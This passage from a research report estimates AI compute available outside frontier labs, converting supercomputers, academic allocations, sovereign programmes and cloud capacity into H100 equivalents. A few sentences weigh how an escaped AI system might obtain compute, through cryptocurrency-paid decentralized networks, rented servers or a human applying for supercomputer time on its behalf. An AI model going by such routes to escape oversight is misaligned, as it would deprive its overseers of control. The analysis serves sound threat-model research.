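Decentralized networks are better suited to work that splits into independent pieces, such as inference and small experiments. AkashML, a service that runs open models on Akash, was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day in early 2026. On the rough assumption that an H100 can process 1,000 tokens a second, this would take about 20 H100s.

Reinforcement learning can also use scattered machines, because much of the compute goes into generating attempts at tasks. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion weights. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. While new weights arrived, the generating machines could keep working with a slightly outdated copy of the model.

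An escaped AI system might find decentralized networks attractive because some accept cryptocurrency, but a frontier model would probably be too large for a gaming card and would need servers with data-centre GPUs. The owner of a rented server could copy the model's weights unless the hardware kept them encrypted during use.

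## Converting public supercomputers and academic allocations

Governments also own large computers and give researchers time on them, usually at no charge. A research group that wins this time can use far more compute than it could afford to rent. But each user gets only a small part of the machine, and most of these supercomputers were built for scientific simulation, so their published speeds are a poor guide to how fast they run AI work. To compare them with a lab's research compute, we need to convert the whole machine into H100e, then one user's allocation into H100-years.

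### Why TOP500 scores mislead

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Simulations of the climate or a nuclear reaction often need that precision, while AI models work well with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. A chip that is fast at one kind of arithmetic can be slow at the other.

The supercomputer Lux opened to researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in November 2026. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reports that it scored 220.79 petaFLOP/s (thousands of trillions of operations a second), about a sixth of the score of Frontier, an older machine at the same laboratory. But in 8-bit arithmetic, Lux peaks at 20,000 petaFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Dividing that by the H100's 1.979 petaFLOP/s gives about 10,100 H100e,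 compared with about 7,300 for Frontier.

Dividing a TOP500 score by the H100's 64-bit peak of 67 trillion operations a second is not a reliable way to convert it to H100e. It gives about 3,300 H100e for Lux, a third of the correct figure, and 20,000 for Frontier, nearly three times the correct figure. No single correction factor can fix these errors because they go in opposite directions.

China's LineShine, the machine at the top of the list, scored 2,198 petaFLOP/s without any GPUs or other accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that it runs only 3.6 times faster when it can use lower-precision numbers. That comes to about 7.9 exaFLOP/s, the peak speed of about 4,000 H100s. LineShine's own peak must be higher than its benchmark result, but it may well have less AI compute than Lux.

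### From accelerators to H100e

A better method is to count the machine's accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips that do most of its arithmetic) and convert them by their peak 8-bit speed, as with any other AI chip.

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses AMD's MI300A, which combines ordinary processor cores and a GPU in one package. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists the machine with 11,340,000 cores. That total counts 24 processor cores and 228 GPU compute units for each MI300A, or 252 in all, so El Capitan has about 45,000 MI300As. AMD rates each one at 1,961 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.99 H100e, so the whole machine has about 44,600 H100e.

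JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, is simpler to convert. Its main part, the JUPITER Booster, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. The GPU has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so JUPITER has about 24,000 H100e. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 GH200s, or about 5,400 H100e.

The same method works for the other large machines that researchers can apply to use. The last column shows what the 64-bit shortcut would give.

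| Machine | Accelerators | H100e per accelerator | H100e | H100e from TOP500 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (Argonne, US) | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 0.84 | 53,600 | 15,100 |
| El Capitan (Livermore, US) | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 0.99 | 44,600 | 27,000 |
| JUPITER (Jülich, Germany) | 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 1.00 | 24,000 | 14,900 |
| Lux (Oak Ridge, US) | 4,030 AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 10,100 | 3,300 |
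| Frontier (Oak Ridge, US) | 37,600 AMD MI250X | 0.19 | 7,300 | 20,200 |
| Isambard-AI (Bristol, UK) | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 1.00 | 5,400 | 3,200 |

Frontier's figure is the least certain because its chips are no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Each chip has 19 percent of an H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic but 39 percent in 16-bit. Using the 16-bit percentage would give Frontier about 14,600 H100e, which is a fairer figure for a group that trains in a 16-bit format, as many do.

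All of these machines are small next to commercial AI sites. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites Epoch AI's November count of a combined 2.12 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the two largest sites Epoch tracks. On average, each site has about 24 times the compute of El Capitan.

#### Two other shortcuts to avoid

Supercomputer centres and chip makers often advertise "AI exaflops", which can easily double a machine's H100e count. Lux's advertised peak is 40 exaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, and dividing that by the H100's 8-bit speed would give 20,200 H100e. Isambard-AI's widely quoted 21 exaFLOP/s assumes the chips can skip half the calculations because many of the numbers are zero. Without that assumption, the figure is just under 11 exaFLOP/s. NVIDIA (2026) advertises more than 7 exaFLOP/s "of AI for science" for a rack of up to 144 of its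 new Vera Rubin GPUs. That is about 49 petaFLOP/s per GPU, almost certainly a 4-bit figure.

Estimates based on electrical power err in the other direction and are too low. El Capitan drew 29.69 MW during the TOP500 test and JUPITER drew 15.79 MW. At the 690 H100e per megawatt used earlier for H100 servers, El Capitan would have about 20,500 H100e and JUPITER about 10,900, less than half the true figures. The rate for H100 servers is based on every component drawing its maximum power, whereas the TOP500 figure is the power the machine actually drew.

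### How researchers get time

Outside scientists get time on the largest US machines open to them mainly through INCITE, a Department of Energy programme. It awards 60 percent of the available time on Aurora, Frontier and Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine. Another programme, ALCC, gets 10 to 30 percent, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). The laboratories' directors can award some of the rest, including small amounts for teams preparing an INCITE proposal.

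INCITE is open to researchers and research organizations anywhere in the world. Its 2026 awards went to universities in the United States, France, Israel and Australia, and to a few companies, including the bank JPMorgan Chase and the fusion start-up Type One Energy. Applicants need a scientific project that makes good use of the machine, and potential scientific impact is the most important criterion. Expert panels review the proposals over four months, while the laboratories check that each team's software is ready to run.

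Applying for an allocation is slower than renting. Applicants for time in 2026 had to submit proposals between 11 April and 16 June 2025, according to the Argonne facility that runs Aurora (ALCF, 2025). Someone who missed the deadline had to wait for the next year's competition or try a smaller programme. An escaped AI system would presumably need a human scientist to apply on its behalf and explain the project to reviewers.

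Strong teams have a reasonable chance of winning an award. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge facility that runs Frontier, reports that researchers submitted 143 proposals for more than 141 million node-hours, and 75 projects received awards. (A node-hour is one node, or server, running for an hour.) The awards listed by INCITE (2026) total about 70 million node-hours, roughly half of what researchers requested.

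An award is a budget of node-hours to use over the year, with no nodes set aside for the project. Researchers submit jobs to a queue and wait for enough nodes to become free. Each job has a time limit, usually a day at most, so a team training a large model has to save its progress, rejoin the queue and continue later.

A team can briefly use far more chips than its average share. AuroraGPT, a project to train AI models for science, received 3 million node-hours on Aurora, enough to run 342 nodes all year or, in principle, all 10,624 nodes for about 12 days. The nodes share a fast network, so they can work together on one training run. This is a big advantage over the short-term rental market, where large linked clusters are scarce.

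### INCITE awards in H100-years

Converting an award takes one more formula:

H100-years = node-hours × H100e per node ÷ 8,760

Each Aurora node has six GPUs, or about 5.05 H100e. Frontier's nodes have four of the slower MI250X chips, which come to 0.77 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic or 1.55 in 16-bit. Polaris uses Nvidia's older A100s and has about 1.26 H100e per node. AuroraGPT's time on Aurora is therefore worth:

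3,000,000 × 5.05 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1,730 H100-years

It also received 75,000 node-hours on Polaris, which add only 11. This appears to be the largest award of 2026.

| Award in 2026 | Node-hours | H100-years | Cost to rent at $2.35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT | 3,000,000 on Aurora, 75,000 on Polaris | 1,740 | $36 million |
| Supernova simulations, Princeton | 2,450,000 on Aurora, 400,000 on Polaris | 1,470 | $30 million |
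| Median award on Aurora | about 800,000 | 460 | $9.5 million |
| Largest award on Frontier alone | 1,400,000 | 124–248 | $2.6–5.1 million |
| Typical award on Frontier | 500,000–1,000,000 | 44–177 | $0.9–3.6 million |

The ranges for Frontier cover both number formats. The choice of machine matters more than the number of node-hours, because an hour on an Aurora node provides three to seven times as much AI compute as an hour on a Frontier node. A median Aurora award provides nearly as much compute as the 486 H100s that the outsider in the earlier example could afford with $10 million a year.

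AuroraGPT's award, equivalent to 1,730 H100-years, would provide about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak. That is roughly enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, but the team plans to build models with from 8 billion to 400 billion or more weights, so it will probably divide the compute among many runs. Scientific codes can also take a lot of work to run efficiently on Aurora's Intel chips. At 20 percent of peak, the award would provide half as many operations.

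Few other projects work on large language models. An Oak Ridge team received 750,000 node-hours on Frontier, or 66 to 133 H100-years, to train Meta's 400-billion-weight Llama 4 Maverick to reason about biology. Another group is building a model with 100 billion weights for veterans' health records. Most of the computing time goes to simulations of stars, aircraft engines, fusion plasmas and the like, and a researcher who wins time for one of these can't simply switch to training chatbots.

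The 75 awards total about 21,000 to 24,000 H100-years. OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025, an estimated 870,000 H100e, could supply that much in nine or ten days.

An award's share of a machine also depends on whether it is measured against the machine's full capacity or the time available to researchers. Aurora would supply 93 million node-hours a year if every node ran all the time, and AuroraGPT got 3.2 percent of that. INCITE's awards on Aurora total about 29 million node-hours. If that is 60 percent of the time available to researchers, the total available is about 49 million, and AuroraGPT got about 6 percent of it. Maintenance, repairs and nodes left idle while the scheduler assembles a large job could explain part of the difference between the two totals.

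### Smaller allocations

Most academic researchers get much less than this. INCITE's awards are often 100 times larger than those of more widely available programmes, according to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. A hundredth of a typical Aurora award is 5,000 to 10,000 node-hours, or about 3 to 6 H100-years. Renting that much would cost roughly $60,000 to $120,000.

Other public programmes include the US National AI Research Resource, the AI access calls of EuroHPC (the European Union's supercomputing partnership) and the UK's AI Research Resource, of which Isambard-AI is a key part, according to HPE (2025). These programmes use different machines, so their awards can't be compared by hours alone. For example, 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI or JUPITER would equal 1.1 H100-years, enough to run eight GPUs for 52 days, while the same number of hours on A100s would equal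 only 0.36 H100-years. One million GPU-hours on either GH200 machine would equal 114 H100-years, still less than a typical INCITE award on Aurora.

The length of an award also affects its usefulness. An award of 10,000 GPU-hours can keep about 14 GPUs running continuously if it must be used within a month, but little more than one if it is spread over a year. The shorter period suits a training run that needs many chips at once, whereas a student testing small models might prefer one GPU all year.

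### Lux and the Genesis Mission

The US government began the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and Lux is its first dedicated supercomputer. AMD helped pay for the machine. About half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission and the rest to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). TechRadar describes AMD's half as for sale, so a company without a government project might be able to buy time on Lux.

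Each Lux node has eight GPUs, or about 20 H100e. The Genesis Mission's half is therefore worth about 4,000 H100-years a year, more than twice AuroraGPT's award. But several projects share it. AMD has named three, which work on fusion power plants, new materials and river forecasting. The Genesis Mission has 297 projects in its first year, and if they all shared that half equally, each would get about 13 H100-years.

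### Solstice, Equinox and other planned machines

In October 2025 the Department of Energy, Nvidia and Oracle announced two much larger machines for Argonne. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Solstice would have 100,000. If each GPU counts as 2.53 H100e, the figure for the GB200, Equinox would provide about 25,000 H100e and Solstice about 253,000, which is more than all six machines in the conversion table combined.

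By the following summer, Argonne was still looking for money to build a machine of that size. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) describes the laboratory's request for partners in a centre with 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia had agreed to supply the chips, but the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. Responses were due on 21 August. This is probably Solstice or its replacement, since the site, supplier and number of GPUs all match, although the article doesn't mention Solstice.

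Private funding could change who gets to use the machine. Argonne asked organizations whether they wanted to use the centre, help pay for it or reserve part of its capacity, and how a group of universities and medical centres might share access. Investors who put in $6 billion will presumably want a large part of the capacity or a return on their money, so researchers might get a much smaller share than INCITE gives them on Aurora. None of these terms was settled when Argonne published its request.

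Argonne says the centre would be the world's largest AI computing resource dedicated to science, engineering and medicine. A frontier lab already has that many GPUs at one site. NVIDIA says OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in Abilene, Texas.

Several other public machines are on the way. Oak Ridge expects delivery of Discovery, Frontier's successor, in 2028. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will get Doudna, which uses Vera Rubin GPUs, and Germany's Leibniz Supercomputing Centre plans to bring Blue Lion, another Vera Rubin machine, online in 2027. NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has announced two more, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos National Laboratory. Mission is for classified work, so ordinary researchers won't be able to use it.

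Public supercomputing is growing slowly for now. In November 2026, 27 machines joined the TOP500, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and the combined score of all 500 rose 4.4 percent in six months. Memory and other components have become hard to buy because AI data centres take so much of the supply.

### One user's share of each machine

The table gives the largest INCITE award found on each of the three machines in the programme, counting only the time on that machine. For JUPITER and Isambard-AI it uses a hypothetical award of 1 million GPU-hours, and for Lux it uses the total time shared by the Genesis Mission's projects. INCITE offers no time on El Capitan, which Livermore uses mainly for classified weapons research. Shares are calculated from all the hours in a year, including those when the machine is unavailable.

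| Machine | H100e | Largest single award | Award in H100-years | Share of machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 53,600 | 3,000,000 node-hours | 1,730 | 3.2% |
| El Capitan | 44,600 | None through INCITE | 0 | 0% |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1,000,000 GPU-hours (hypothetical) | 114 | 0.5% |
| Lux | 10,100 | 1,750,000 node-hours (shared by many projects) | 4,000 | 40% |
| Frontier | 7,300–14,600 | 1,400,000 node-hours | 124–248 | 1.7% |
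| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 1,000,000 GPU-hours (hypothetical) | 114 | 2.1% |
| Polaris | 700 | 400,000 node-hours | 58 | 8% |

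## Counting government-backed AI compute

Scientific supercomputers are a small part of the AI compute that governments have promised. Many governments also sponsor sovereign compute, meaning AI capacity for national use, and often announce it in gigawatts or hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Far fewer GPUs are running so far, and American companies will use many of those still to come.

### What counts as government-backed

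A government can have very different amounts of control over compute described as national.

| Arrangement | Example | Who decides how the chips are used |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned machine | Isambard-AI in Britain | A public body, through allocations |
| Subsidized access | IndiaAI Mission | The government chooses the users, but private companies own the chips |
| State-backed company | Humain in Saudi Arabia | The company, which needs paying customers |
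| Private campus presented as a national project | Stargate UAE | Mostly the tenants |

Subsidies don't necessarily add any chips. If India's government pays part of a start-up's bill at a local cloud company, those GPUs may already be counted as rentable capacity. Governments can have even less control over private projects. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 GPUs in Israel by 2030, but the Israeli government won't necessarily control any of them.

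### From announcement to running chips

The simplest way to keep these programmes comparable is to record four dated amounts for each, all in H100e. Announced capacity is what the government or company says it intends to build. Funded capacity is backed by money or a firm order. Delivered chips have reached the country, and running chips are doing work for users. Export approval is a separate step that usually comes before delivery, and a programme can have approval for chips it hasn't yet paid for.

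Announcements also overlap. Stargate UAE's 1 GW is part of a 5 GW campus, so the two don't add up to 6 GW. Only running chips can go into today's ratio, after two deductions:

outside compute = running H100e − H100e used by frontier labs − H100e already counted elsewhere

The table applies this to three Gulf programmes. The figures are approximate because they assume the GB200's 1,210 H100e per megawatt when converting from power, and 2.5 H100e for each chip whose model is unspecified.

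| | Stargate UAE | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1 GW, or 1.2 million H100e | 1.7 GW in 2027, or 2.1 million H100e | 300,000 chips, or 750,000 H100e |
| Ordered or being built | 200 MW, or 240,000 H100e | 84 MW of Nvidia chips, or about 100,000 H100e | Export approval only |
| Delivered | A first batch of chips by May 2026 | Some Nvidia and AMD chips | None known |
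| Running | None in August 2026 | Some, number not given | None known |
| Main users | OpenAI and Oracle | Saudi customers, Nebius, a US client | US companies and the state company QAI |

#### Stargate UAE

The UAE's state-backed AI company G42 is building the 1 GW cluster, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Tech Gist Africa's *G42's Stargate UAE*. The first 200 MW was due in 2026. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) cites TrendForce's estimate that 200 MW would run about 100,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. That comes to 250,000 H100e, close to the 240,000 in the table.

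By August 2026, the builders had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and were installing equipment inside. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) quotes Greg Jasmin, chief commercial officer of Khazna Data Centers, who expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year. Jasmin has a reason to reassure customers, but his account of the buildings is specific and easy to check from satellite images.

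The rest of the campus is harder to rely on. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states in March and later named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the UAE now plans a network of smaller sites, some perhaps underground. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the schedule. Power is another obstacle. At its full 5 GW, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

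Running capacity can also fall. The March attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in September their services were still disrupted.

#### Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that the company already has Nvidia and AMD chips serving customers, including government bodies, but doesn't give the number of chips.

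Its recent orders are easier to estimate. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain will install about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs in the last quarter of 2026, using 14 MW. If each B300 counts as roughly 2.3 H100e, the same as a B200, they come to 14,000 H100e. Another 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, using 70 MW, should follow from mid-2027. They would add at least 85,000 H100e, and probably much more because Vera Rubin is more efficient than the GB200.

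The 84 MW in these orders is 5 percent of the 1.7 GW that Humain wants in 2027. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes a joint venture with AMD and Cisco that plans up to 250 MW from 2027. Together, the Nvidia and AMD plans cover about a fifth of the target. Humain says it wants to sign up customers before it builds and then use their contracts to raise money, so reaching 1.7 GW depends on demand that it may not find in time.

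#### Qatar

The US approved 300,000 chips for Qatar in November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) puts their value at tens of billions of dollars. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the remaining 100,000 or more will go to QAI, the state company. If the chips are similar to the GB300, 100,000 of them would equal about 250,000 H100e. That would be a large national resource, but so far the US has only given permission to buy the chips.

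### How tenants get counted twice

OpenAI's compute total includes the data centres it rents, wherever they are. If OpenAI uses all of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW, those 240,000 H100e count as the lab's compute. Listing them as Emirati compute too would count the same chips on both sides of the ratio. For example, if the UAE's own researchers and companies could direct 20,000 H100e, adding Stargate would make their compute appear to be 260,000 H100e, 13 times the actual amount.

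American cloud companies cause a similar problem even when no frontier lab is involved. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to open a Saudi cloud region by the end of 2026. A Saudi start-up could rent GPUs there, but those GPUs would already be part of Amazon's fleet and the rental market, so listing them again under Saudi Arabia wouldn't add any compute that outsiders could use.

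Several companies could announce the same block of chips, and Humain's deal with Nebius is an example. Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW from late 2027 at a site in Oxagon, on the Red Sea. The infrastructure company DataVolt is developing the site with Humain and will own and operate it. Nebius rents GPUs to companies such as Microsoft and Meta, so DataVolt, Humain, Nebius and a Nebius customer could each announce the same 50 MW. The safest rule is to count it once, under whoever finally uses the chips.

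American companies seem likely to take most of the new Gulf capacity. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the UAE may import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20 percent for G42. In Qatar, the state company's share could be as low as a third. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 MW is for a single unnamed US client, which leaves Humain about 40 percent. These shares may still overstate national use, since all three companies could rent their own chips to foreigners.

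A host government has some influence over a tenant that keeps chips on its territory, because it could cut off the power or threaten to seize the site. That is a good reason to record where the chips are, but this influence wouldn't let an Emirati research group run experiments on them.

### What export licences change

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of the most advanced AI chips. Its decisions have determined how many chips reach the Gulf states and who may own them. In 2025 the US authorized Saudi Arabia and the UAE to buy up to 35,000 chips each. If all of the UAE's chips were GB300s, they would fill about a third of Stargate's first 200 MW.

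Saudi Arabia's limit is just large enough for Humain's 27,000 new Nvidia GPUs. Humain's Vera Rubin order works out to 3,300 watts per GPU, so 1.7 GW would hold about 510,000 of them, nearly 15 times the number authorized in 2025. To fill 1.7 GW, Humain will need much larger approvals, or tenants that can get their own.

Since 10 July 2026, the UAE's government and a list of approved companies have been able to import AI chips without a licence, which covers most of the country's big projects. The list includes G42 and its subsidiary Core42, along with American companies such as OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Freifeld (2026), *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*. In return, the UAE reaffirmed that it would make matching investments in American AI data centres (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*).

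The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user have approval, and approval for government agencies doesn't extend to companies the government owns, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). A new Emirati start-up that wants its own cluster would still need a licence or its own approval. G42 and Core42 could also lose their place on the list. They have until 6 April 2027 to become US companies, and otherwise must apply to stay on it. Their approval expires automatically on that date unless the bureau acts, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. OpenAI and Oracle don't face that deadline, so the rules favour the campus's tenants over the state-backed company building it.

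A second rule, in force since 19 November, restricts who can use the chips once they are running. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from renting abroad what they can't import. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for its chips if it gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the format:

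12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives a similar figure of about 750. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, although commercial recommender systems are exempt. Humain could therefore rent a few hundred GPUs to a Chinese company but would need permission to provide a cluster large enough for serious model training.

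Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the same rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. National programmes in those countries may therefore have to wait longer for chips than American cloud companies operating nearby. Elsewhere the rules have become simpler. The rule formally ends a worldwide licence requirement, dating from January 2025, that the government had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). For most of Europe, India, Japan and South Korea, money and electricity are now bigger obstacles than licences.

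### Programmes in Asia, Europe and Canada

The EU's gigafactories and the French campus would each be at least as large as Stargate UAE, while the other programmes are smaller. Most are meant mainly for local users. Most of the amounts below come from government announcements in 2024 and 2025, so the totals may have grown since.

| Programme | Announced | Funded or running | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
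| IndiaAI Mission | 38,000 GPUs | Private clouds offer them at subsidized prices | Indian start-ups and researchers |
| South Korea | Over 260,000 GPUs, up to 50,000 for the government | About 13,000 bought in 2025 | Korean companies and universities |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to five sites of about 100,000 chips | A plan to raise €20 billion | European companies and researchers |
| Britain's AI Research Resource | Twentyfold expansion by 2030 | Isambard-AI, 5,400 H100e | Researchers and small companies |
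| France | A 1.4 GW campus near Paris | 1,456 H100s in the Jean Zay supercomputer | Researchers, and later private tenants |
| Japan | Subsidies for domestic clouds | 6,128 H200s in the ABCI 3.0 supercomputer | Researchers and Japanese companies |
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years | Money for data centres, a supercomputer and access | Canadian researchers and companies |

Through its subsidy programme, India's government gave the start-up Sarvam AI the use of 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. That is about 2,050 H100-years, more than the 1,740 in the largest INCITE award of 2026. But private clouds agreed to offer the programme's 38,000 GPUs, and they can presumably rent them to other customers when the programme doesn't need them.

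Most of the 260,000 GPUs in South Korea's headline figure are for private companies. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the internet company Naver planned to buy more than 200,000 of them for their own factories, research and services. The government's first purchase was roughly 10,000 B200s and 3,000 H200s (about 26,000 H100e), which Korean cloud companies run on its behalf.

The EU's plan would provide about 1.25 million H100e if all five gigafactories installed chips like the GB300. The European Commission expects much of the money to come from private investors, who will want paying customers. Sites of this size take years to build, so none of this capacity should count as running in 2026.

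Britain's public and private AI compute programmes have similar-sounding goals but very different users. Expanding the public AI Research Resource twentyfold would bring it to about 109,000 H100e by 2030, if Isambard-AI is the baseline. OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia announced the private programme, Stargate UK, in 2025, with up to 8,000 GPUs at first. It is meant for OpenAI's models, so its chips should be counted with OpenAI's, as in the UAE.

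Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, is backing a 1.4 GW campus near Paris with the French AI company Mistral, Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX. The partners haven't said who will rent it, so its capacity can't yet be counted under France, Mistral or anyone else.

Canada has published spending figures rather than chip counts. Its plan includes up to C$300 million (roughly US$215 million) to help companies pay for compute. At $2.35 an hour, that would rent a little over 10,000 H100-years, spread over several years and many companies.

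### China

China could be the largest government-backed holder of compute, but nobody outside the country can say how much of its capacity the state controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e of the 20 million sold. It puts all mainland buyers in one category, so the figure doesn't separate a private company like Tencent from a state telecom operator or a city government's computing centre.

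The estimate also excludes smuggled chips (over 100,000 in 2024, by one estimate) and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Neither would bring China close to the American cloud companies. The estimate may overstate what China's domestic chips can do. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's computing power, but only by rated speed, and its chips may perform less well in practice.

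Export approvals are a particularly bad guide to how many chips reach China. The US approved sales of nearly 880,000 AI chips to China, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Those chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, would nearly double the country's total. Yet Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China was only $2.4 billion in the three months to October, which would pay for about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Nvidia has since halted all H200 shipments to China, including approved ones.

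### Who owns the compute that frontier labs don't use

Governments are offering many gigawatts of compute. To tell whether this makes them the largest holders of compute outside the frontier labs, we need to compare the chips they have running with those Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have left after the labs take their share.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owns around a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta roughly a tenth. Microsoft owns just under 3.5 million H100e and Amazon about 2.5 million, according to longform.social, which cites Epoch AI. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 70 percent of Google's and Meta's chips were running at the end of 2025. The table uses the same share for Microsoft and Amazon, which is an assumption.

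| Company | H100e owned | H100e running | Frontier labs' use, at most | Left over, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 3.4 million | 2.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 2.4 million | 1.7 million | 0.7 million |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 1.75 million | 1.2 million | 0.6 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.7 million | 1.0 million | 0.7 million |

The fourth column is deliberately too high because the split of each lab's rented chips between clouds isn't public. It counts all of OpenAI's compute under Microsoft, although OpenAI also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. It counts all of Anthropic's compute under Amazon, and counts every Anthropic chip that isn't a Trainium2 again under Google. Even so, the four companies have at least 3.2 million H100e left. That total uses median estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab, which are uncertain. If their true use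 were at the top of Epoch AI's ranges, the total would fall to about 1.6 million.

The national programmes are far behind. The running or purchased chips listed for India, South Korea, Britain, France and Japan come to about 77,000 H100e, if every IndiaAI GPU is counted as a full H100. The other five large supercomputers converted earlier, from Aurora to Frontier, raise the total to about 217,000. Humain's running chips would increase it somewhat, but even another 100,000 would leave the total below Meta's remainder alone.

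China is the only possible exception. If 70 percent of its 1 million H100e were running, the country would have about as much compute as Meta has left over. The state would have to control almost all of that compute to match Meta, which is unlikely because Alibaba and Tencent are among the main buyers. Even then, the state would be well short of Google.

The claim looks more plausible if announced compute counts. Stargate UAE, Humain's 2027 target, Qatar's chips, South Korea's 260,000 GPUs and the EU's gigafactories add up to about 6 million H100e, nearly twice the four companies' minimum remainder. But that total includes OpenAI's chips in Abu Dhabi and Samsung's in South Korea, and some of it won't arrive until 2030. The cloud companies are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the four companies and Oracle increased their share of the world's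 compute from 63 percent at the start of 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

Most of Google's and Meta's remaining chips, though, already run advertising, search and recommendations or serve cloud customers, and moving them to a new research project would cost those businesses money. A government that owns 26,000 H100e can give all of it to one project, so it may be able to put more compute into a single piece of research than its small share of the world total suggests.

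## Working out the ratio for different outside buyers

Anyone with enough money could in principle rent as much compute as an AI system gets inside a lab, so each internal grant has a market price. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis put one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour, or $20,586 for an H100-year. The table prices the four grants at that rate and at $2.95 an hour, the implied H100 price in late November.

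| Grant | H100e | Annual rent at $2.35 an hour | Annual rent at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 870 | $18 million | $22 million |
| 1% | 8,700 | $179 million | $225 million |
| 10% | 87,000 | $1.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 100% | 870,000 | $17.9 billion | $22.5 billion |

One-year contracts cost $2.10 to $2.70 in April, judging by SemiAnalysis's price history, so $2.35 is still a fair price for a buyer who signed that spring. Someone signing in late November would probably have paid closer to $2.95. The ratios below use $2.35, and using $2.95 instead would raise every renter's ratio by about a quarter.

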